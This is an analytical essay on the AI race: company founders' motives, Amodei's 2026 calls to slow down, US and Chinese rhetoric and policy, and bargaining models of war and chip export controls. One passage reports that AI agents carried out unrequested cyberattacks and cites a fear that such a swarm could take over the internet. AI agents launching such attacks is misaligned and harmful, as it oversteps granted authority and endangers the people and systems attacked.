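Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that they hoped to make AI safer across the industry than it would have been without them. Anthropic would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods and show that a responsible company could succeed, so that others would copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

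He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that wants to improve the race by example therefore has to be one of the leading competitors.

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it realistic. Altman had used much the same argument on him eight years earlier. At the trial, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk argued that AI would be safe only if nobody trying to profit from it controlled it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's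 lawyer told the jury that what Musk cares about is "Elon Musk being on top", as Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reports. The jury did not have to choose between these accounts because it found in May that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

By 2023, DeepMind had three rivals whose founders had all cited the danger of leaving AI to somebody else. Each newcomer thought it would be more trustworthy than the companies already there. That belief creates Tan's "saviour premium", which can by itself make every competitor hurry. In most versions of the race that Armstrong and colleagues studied, extra teams make disaster more likely. One reader of the emails on LessWrong argues that Musk greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously faced no real competition.

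The founders' fear seems to have made the race faster and more crowded, but there would probably have been a race without it. Large companies were already investing heavily. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, had about 100,000 of the chips used for training and that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000.

### How far Amodei would slow down

Amodei has argued about China more fully than any other head of an AI company, and his position changed during 2026. In a newspaper article, Amodei (2025) and a co-author urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", but added that the incentive to keep going would be strong unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

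In January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei already considered AI a threat to humanity's existence. But Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that he thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would continue even if democracies slowed down. The Decoder reports that he also favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes well beyond defence. Chinese officials who read the essay would have reason to see an American lead as a threat to their own survival, even if Amodei wanted only to protect democracy.

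In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, Amodei fears that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and draw in as much of the world as possible. He also worries about companies like his own, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be in sole charge of AI.

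Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the two countries are neck and neck, and Anthropic expects this to make companies release models faster and with fewer precautions, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It was therefore asking for a lasting lead rather than a decisive strategic advantage, though it also wrote of an "overwhelming" American advantage as a deterrent.

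The point about close races is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But a longer lead could also raise the enmity between the two sides. In that model, if doubling the American lead also doubled China's enmity, the Americans would have no more room for caution than before. Bauschard (2026) similarly objects in *The Race to What?* that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out.

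In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) then called for AI companies to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

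Fear of China still limited how much Amodei thought the democracies could slow down. Bauschard reports that he wrote they could slow by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that if those projects pulled ahead, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make AI safer. But he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's next essay. Using up the whole lead would therefore give them at most one year, the shorter of the two delays he wants. It would also leave the two countries level, which Anthropic had warned against in May. To get the time he asks for, American companies would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too.

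*America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that America might be able to slow down without losing its lead, because the foreign developers who follow it would slow down too. The article admits that this is speculation. Bauschard questions whether anyone can measure the lead, since one country could have the better model while the other has more robots and factories using AI. He also points out that Amodei expects AI to be hard to control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will obey the Chinese government.

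Amodei had become more afraid of losing control of AI, though no less afraid of China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, greater fear of losing control is enough to turn a state that always races into one that would pause if its rival did. Pressure from employees may also have influenced him, since a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has reason to listen to them. Puel notes that Anthropic staff had publicly warned of human extinction in the week before the essay, and Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, mention an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the technology.

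### From essays to action

Altman and Musk welcomed the September essay within hours. According to Parekh, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, did too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, did not welcome it.

In the essay of 30 November, Amodei still called stopping AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he now asked for laws. Companies would have to assess the risks of a model from the start of training, and the government could block the training itself as well as the release. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh lists the steps that Anthropic took on its own:

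- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.
- It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.
- It began moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work.

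Amodei describes these as experiments, not permanent commitments. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes in a second post that they proposed no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement.

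### The explanation from profit

The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks money explains the companies' behaviour better than fear does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In September Anthropic was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion.

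Karpf also argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, because it would require rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs, and a slowdown helps whichever company is ahead. He doubts that the outside evaluators would restrain anyone, since even bank supervisors have authority only because the law gives it to them. Anthropic offers even junior staff about $400,000 a year, so evaluators on ordinary pay would soon be applying for jobs there, while those on similar pay would depend on funders with a stake in the company.

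He is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to impose outside evaluators on every leading company, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for regulation like that of aircraft, with a government able to block a dangerous model. The November proposals went further. But a company can want strict rules and still choose the ones that suit it best, so these proposals don't rebut the charge about commercial advantage.

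Anthropic replies that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so having a careful developer at the frontier is better than having none. Whether that is better depends on how much the careful developer speeds up everyone else, and Amodei admits that a leader has this effect. His evidence that Anthropic has done more good than harm is his own account of how rivals responded to its recruits and of the revenue and lead it gave up. Nobody can check the overall result, because there is no industry without Anthropic to compare with.

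### What would tell fear from profit

For most of this history, either motive would have led a company to build better AI quickly. The two would lead to different conduct in a few situations.

| Situation | If the company mainly fears a bad winner | If it mainly wants profit or power |
|---|---|---|
| The rival it set out to stop falls behind | It slows down | It presses on and may name a new rival |
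| A more careful company takes the lead | It helps that company, or stops racing it | It competes harder |
| A proposed limit would cost it its position | It accepts, provided the limit binds its rivals too | It backs only limits that hurt its rivals more |
| Its country's lead over China grows | It uses the extra time for safety | It uses the extra time to sell more |

OpenAI did not slow down once it saw itself as ahead of Google, the company it had set out to stop. In a December 2024 post, it called itself the leading AI laboratory and said that America must remain the global leader in AI. Altman had argued in a newspaper that July that the world must choose between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. China had replaced Google as the rival to beat. As with the Manhattan Project, the work continued after the fear that started it had faded. This evidence is imperfect, though,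 because Google was never far behind and China was a serious competitor by then.

OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival has not slowed the race either. Anthropic, which many former OpenAI researchers founded citing safety, had overtaken OpenAI by 2026, and the two companies still compete. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is not safer or that AGI is not yet close enough for the promise to apply. OpenAI decides both questions itself, so the promise hardly constrains it.

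Anthropic's record is better but still mixed. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, cited its decision that September to stop serving companies under Chinese control, even those based outside China. The decision turned away paying customers, but it also made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Anthropic's models. The limits the company proposed in November would first bind the most capable models, which in late 2026 were its own. A six-week delay is also a sacrifice when, by Amodei's estimate, the American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to expect the caution to cost them much.

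Support from the others is harder to interpret. A company in second or third place gains if the leader has to slow down, so Altman and Musk had both a selfish and a public-spirited reason to welcome the September plan. OpenAI's pause in training would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had said how long the pause would last and what would end it.

Nobody has yet faced the last situation in the table. Under Amodei's rule, the democracies may slow down by as much as their lead, so a two-year lead should permit a slowdown of up to two years. Anthropic's May 2026 paper did not describe such a slowdown. In its better scenario, the American lead keeps growing, new models keep arriving, and Chinese companies sell to little more than a handful of autocracies. Amodei wrote his September essay after that paper and may now want to use the lead differently. If America pulls further ahead and Anthropic presses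 for a longer delay, even while losing customers to American rivals, that would be strong evidence that fear had been driving the company.

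## How governments talk about winning, and whether they act on it

American AI companies now justify their speed mainly by pointing to China, so their argument depends partly on what the American and Chinese governments want. Officials in both countries say that falling behind in AI would be dangerous. Many in Washington also say that dominance is a goal in itself.

### American aims from 2021 to 2026

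In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its final report, from March 2021, is mainly about fear. The commissioners wrote that America was not ready to "defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within ten years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. But they also proposed some mutual restraint, such as asking Russia and China to promise that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

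The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, went further in November 2024. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was itself racing towards AGI. The original Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone, so the comparison gives little support to anyone who expects such a programme to end when the danger does.

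The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump wrote in it that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports. But David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", a matter of market share. Sriram Krishnan, another Trump adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", according to Transformer. Neither man was describing a decisive strategic advantage, but a Chinese official could easily have read the plan's first line as describing one.

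Trump was blunter in September 2026. On the 13th, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In a social media post quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), he argued that China would gain most from a slowdown and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

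On the 22nd, Trump told the United Nations that America led China "by a lot" (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026). In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later he said he didn't believe the race would have a second place, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026). By early October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to a headline in The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

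Trump's refusal to slow down comes partly from fear, since he worries that China would benefit if America paused. But a government that feared only Chinese domination, and really had a large lead, could give up some of that lead to be more careful. Trump also told the United Nations that he wouldn't "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, which is an argument about what there is to gain. His stated reasons therefore fit ambition at least as well as fear. He may privately think the lead is small, as Amodei does, in which case fear would better explain his refusal.

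Other American politicians sound more frightened. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in June that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain. Mast's description omits the possibility that China is also afraid. His view resembles each AI company's belief that it would be a safer winner than its rivals.

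| American statement | What it feared | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China overtaking America within ten years | A lead, with a few rules for both sides |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | China reaching AGI first | To finish first |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A rival setting the world's technical standards | "Global dominance", which some officials understood as market share |
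| Trump, September 2026 | China gaining from an American slowdown | To keep the lead and win outright |

### Why Chinese leaders fear being behind

Chinese leaders often explain the need for advanced technology by recalling the "century of humiliation". Between 1839, when the First Opium War began, and the Communist victory in 1949, foreign powers repeatedly defeated China, seized territory and forced it to trade on their terms. Children learn the lesson as a saying, "the backward get beaten". Stalin used almost the same words in 1931 to justify rapid industrialisation. Mao wrote in 1963 that China would inevitably be beaten if its economy and technology stayed far behind those of the imperialist countries.

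The saying has a real basis. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre notes that China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 but 6% by 1900, after Europe had industrialised. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as steam power could reasonably fear that this will happen again.

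Taken literally, the saying is a reason to catch up, not to dominate. But it leaves open how far ahead a country must be to be safe. The Communist Party also has its own reason to repeat it, because the party bases much of its claim to rule on having ended the humiliation. As in Serbia, leaders can use the memory of real events for their own purposes.

Xi Jinping has applied the lesson to technology for years. In May 2018 he told a meeting of China's leading scientists that a country can't get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. He added that China could protect its economy and defences only if it controlled these technologies itself. A few weeks earlier, the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, which nearly ruined the company. Xi's fear in this speech was of depending on a supplier that might turn hostile.

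Xi has also spoken of winning. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that AI would help China "win the initiative in global technological competition". The government's 2017 AI plan already aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi again called for self-reliance, but he also warned the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks.

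China's proposals for governing AI combine the same motives. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, a clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 the prime minister, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Its headquarters will be in China. The proposals would suit both a weaker country that wants rules to stop a stronger one from monopolising AI and an ambitious country that wants to host the body that writes those rules.

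Chinese scholars see danger in how Americans talk about AI. An essay from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that defining the relationship as a race will "reinforce division and mistrust". An article on China-US Focus adds that, with distrust this deep, many in China think formal cooperation on sensitive technology isn't worth the risk. These writers may be sincere, but their advice would also suit a country that is behind and wants the leading country to ease off.

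### What Washington has done

The US government has acted less dramatically than its speeches suggest. Scharre applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term "arms race" for countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year rather than the usual 4% or 5%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre thought this was far too little for an arms race and that "security dilemma" described the rivalry better.

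The Pentagon's AI requests have since grown by 31% a year, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The gap between $5 billion and $800 million, only a year apart, shows how much the total depends on what counts as AI. Even $5 billion is small next to what companies spend. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American AI companies are spending more than $700 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026 combined.

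The government has not taken over this work. The nearest it has come to a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that explicitly made the comparison. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the mission (2025) describes an effort to use AI for scientific discovery by connecting national laboratories, supercomputers and data, not a government project to build AGI. According to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster while keeping their systems "robust, steerable, controllable".

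Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the White House accord of September 2026 for companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government set on a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to do. Washington seems to be acting more like a government promoting a favoured industry. That is some comfort to China, but the industry's leading companies intend to build superintelligence, and the government is removing obstacles for them.

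### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that China is not racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He writes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China neither talks nor behaves in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They add that AI development still lacks the secrecy and tight controls of the nuclear arms race.

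China's main plans support this view. Transformer reports that the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The state planning commission has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also not gathered the country's scarce computing power into one place, as a serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require.

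These sources are not fully independent. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both. But other specialists have reached similar conclusions. Karson Elmgren of RAND thinks the Chinese government cares more about "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading", according to The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?*.

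The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. His company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Chinese models are also catching up. *The US-China AI war heats up* describes China as quickly eroding a lead that Americans had thought secure. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, agrees that the gap is narrowing but sees no sign that Chinese AI is about to start improving itself.

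Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, while the big American companies together spend about $350 billion. Other Chinese companies are spending too, but nothing suggests that they make up the difference. China may still want to race but lack the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If shortages explain China's restraint, getting more chips could lead it to race.

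A secret programme like the Soviet one on biological weapons is also possible, but it would probably need data centres too big to hide easily. If China gained a large new supply of chips, how it used them would be better evidence of its aims. A government that mainly wanted growth would spread them among factories, hospitals and ordinary businesses, while one bent on superintelligence would give most of them to one or two laboratories and stop publishing the results.

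For now, the Chinese government seems to be keeping pace and trying to become independent of American suppliers. But its present plans don't show what it would do if America paused, which is what an American who fears domination needs to know. Rapley writes that Beijing sees runaway AI as a problem for the Americans to solve by slowing down themselves, and that it doesn't intend to slow down for their sake.

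### How companies sold the race in Washington

American fear of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China published its AI plan. Companies soon used that fear to argue for government funding and against regulation. Transformer recounts that Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that limits on technology such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors.

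Defence contractors made a similar case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

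Companies have also used China as an argument against rules at home. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the government on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave the rivalry as a reason for every request, including looser copyright rules. In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

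Companies have used the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic argues that America must keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes them, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. They can't both be right about how to respond to the danger, and each company's position suits its business. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat.

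Transformer has a stake in this subject, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported some of the research groups behind the Biden administration's chip controls. The article discloses this and criticises those groups, so the connection doesn't seem to have softened its account. The history shows that companies amplified the fear and profited from it, but not that they invented it, since the Chinese plan that started the alarm was real.

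### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2017 Paul Mozur of the *New York Times*, citing two professors who had advised the Chinese government, reported that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. China's AI plan followed. It alarmed Americans, who then wrote plans of their own. Each government could blame the other's latest plan for starting the rivalry.

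Race talk can reinforce this cycle by making a rival think America is less likely to hold back. In the earlier trust dilemma, where the loser is dominated, a Chinese government that was 85% sure of American restraint would hold back, while one that was 80% sure would race. Talk of a race with no second place also makes losing sound terrible, which raises the confidence China needs to hold back.

A little direct evidence suggests that the words matter. Transformer reports that when the Action Plan came out, during an AI conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that its first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. If others had the same experience, the plan weakened the people in China most likely to favour restraint. American restrictions may have had a similar effect. Some analysts cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the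 United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* think they sped up Chinese progress by forcing China to rely on itself.

Few experiments have tested how talk of an AI race affects public opinion. In the closest one, Jing and colleagues showed Americans interviews about China, but the interviews were about economic ties rather than an AI race. A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe suggests that the public isn't demanding a race. On average, people leaned towards spending more on military AI to keep up with China, but also towards working with China to avoid an arms race.

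The idea of a race can do harm even without a rival. Scharre warns that armed forces that believe they are in a race may field AI before testing it properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to meet a deadline, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That deadline came from a budget, so fear of an enemy could plausibly do worse.

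Many American officials would reply that they are only describing a real danger. China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. It has capable companies whose founders want AGI, and a government that imprisons its critics and threatens Taiwan. A lobbyist who profits from a warning may still be right. The Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb even if American officials had said nothing. On this view, politicians who avoided the word "race" would leave the public unprepared without reducing the danger.

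This reply defends vigilance better than it defends particular claims. The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017 has never come to light, and Wang's claim about spending is misleading now that American companies spend so much more than Chinese ones. These errors resemble the missile gap. The wording of a true warning also affects how much harm it does. "China may overtake us" signals to Beijing that Americans are worried, while "we will achieve global dominance" signals that they are a threat.

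Speeches probably matter less than construction. Chinese planners can see hundreds of billions of dollars going into American data centres, which would worry them even if Trump never mentioned AI again. But people can't tell from a data centre what its owners want to do with it, so they judge by what the owners have said. Race talk is therefore unlikely to have created the rivalry on its own, but it makes the most frightening explanation of the other side's conduct easier to believe.

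### Countries that cannot win

Most governments have no prospect of reaching superintelligence first. They fear depending on foreign AI more than losing the race, because a country that runs its hospitals, banks and army on another country's AI could lose access in a dispute or have to accept the supplier's terms. In Europe this fear now concerns America as much as China. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that the EU relied on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. He also found that American companies had developed about 70% of the world's most important AI models since 2017.

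The worry became more concrete in 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court. But many European officials concluded, as Xi had from the ZTE affair, that another government can use a country's foreign suppliers against it.

European governments are trying to partly keep up with the Americans, but do not expect to overtake them. They are funding very large computing centres and supporting local companies such as the French developer Mistral. India subsidises computing power for its own researchers and start-ups. The United Arab Emirates has tied itself more closely to the United States, and agreed in 2025 to build an enormous data centre campus with American companies. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum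 in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies.

Both superpowers offer these countries a way out of dependence, but each offer would leave them partly dependent on the superpower making it. *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (White House, 2026) reports that the American delegation to the February 2026 summit rejected global governance in favour of what it called "real AI sovereignty". American policy is to sell allies complete packages of chips, models, security and applications (White House, *Fact Sheet* on AI exports, 2025). The buyer gets excellent technology but relies on America for repairs, updates and new chips. China offers a seat in its new organisation and open-weight models that a country can keep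 running even if Beijing disapproves, though the country would still need someone to supply the next version.

Many governments are dealing with both. On 2 September 2026, less than seven weeks after the signing in Shanghai, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and the European Union, agreed a joint statement supporting innovation. Others want rules that would constrain the powerful. At the United Nations that month, President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and the largest technology companies, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading countries to share what they learn about new dangers.

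The countries most exposed to domination have mostly sought allies, rules and some AI capacity of their own, and none has set out to dominate. This is evidence against the idea that fear alone makes a group want overpowering strength, although these countries also lack the means to get it. European governments now want their own AI partly because they trust America less than West Germany did when it did without nuclear weapons of its own.

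## Holding back or attacking a rival's programme

If a government can't be sure of developing AI faster than a rival, it can try to slow the rival down by refusing to sell it chips, sabotaging its data centres or, at the extreme, going to war. War is the hardest of these to explain because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually do better to agree on a division that reflected their strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, attributed some wars to a commitment problem, in which a country that will later be stronger can't make a believable promise now.

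### Why a declining country may fight now

Suppose countries A and B are dividing something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of its value. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year to B and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to A. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 for B and 40 for A.

Now suppose A is growing and will soon have a 60% chance of winning. It could then get 48 by fighting, so it will demand at least that much, leaving B with up to 52. B is still better off waiting. But if A is about to gain a decisive advantage and will be certain to win, it will demand at least 80 and leave B no more than 20. B then does better to fight now, despite a 40% chance of losing everything. A could promise to keep to the 60–40 split, but nothing would make it do so once it was stronger.

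Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let *Δ* be the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* the share of the prize that war destroys. If B cares enough about the long run that one more good year makes little difference, it will fight when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is B's loss from letting the shift happen, and the right side is the total loss from fighting. A decisive advantage makes *Δ* about as large as it can be.

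| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning that makes B fight |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than about 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than about 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than about 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

These thresholds assume that B keeps everything the two countries save by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, A takes the savings by pushing B down to what it could get by fighting later. In the example where A's chance rises only to 60%, B would get 0.4 × 80 = 32 later, which is less than the 48 it can get by fighting today, so it fights. Slower growth by A gives B less reason to fight, because A can offer B very good terms for years before it is strong enough to revise them.

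B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States. The fear was that control of the Gulf's oil would give Iraq great bargaining power over Americans, which is a form of domination.

The two countries that raced to build data centres could have stopped if each had understood that the other meant no harm. In Fearon's model, A and B already understand each other perfectly, but this doesn't prevent the war, because A's demands will grow with its strength whatever it intends now. A can avoid the war only by limiting its new power or sharing it. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war.

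### American controls on chips

The same problem arises when countries bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Similarly, selling advanced chips to a rival brings in money now but may strengthen the rival later.

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in technologies such as advanced chips it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal had no upper limit, so Chinese officials could not tell from it how large a lead the Americans would need to feel safe.

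The US has since both tightened and loosened the policy. Nvidia designed weaker chips that the first rules allowed, and in October 2023 the US government closed loopholes and widened the controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China within the tighter limits. It let sales resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

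That December, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The default had previously been to refuse licences for such sales. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, told officials to judge each application on its merits.

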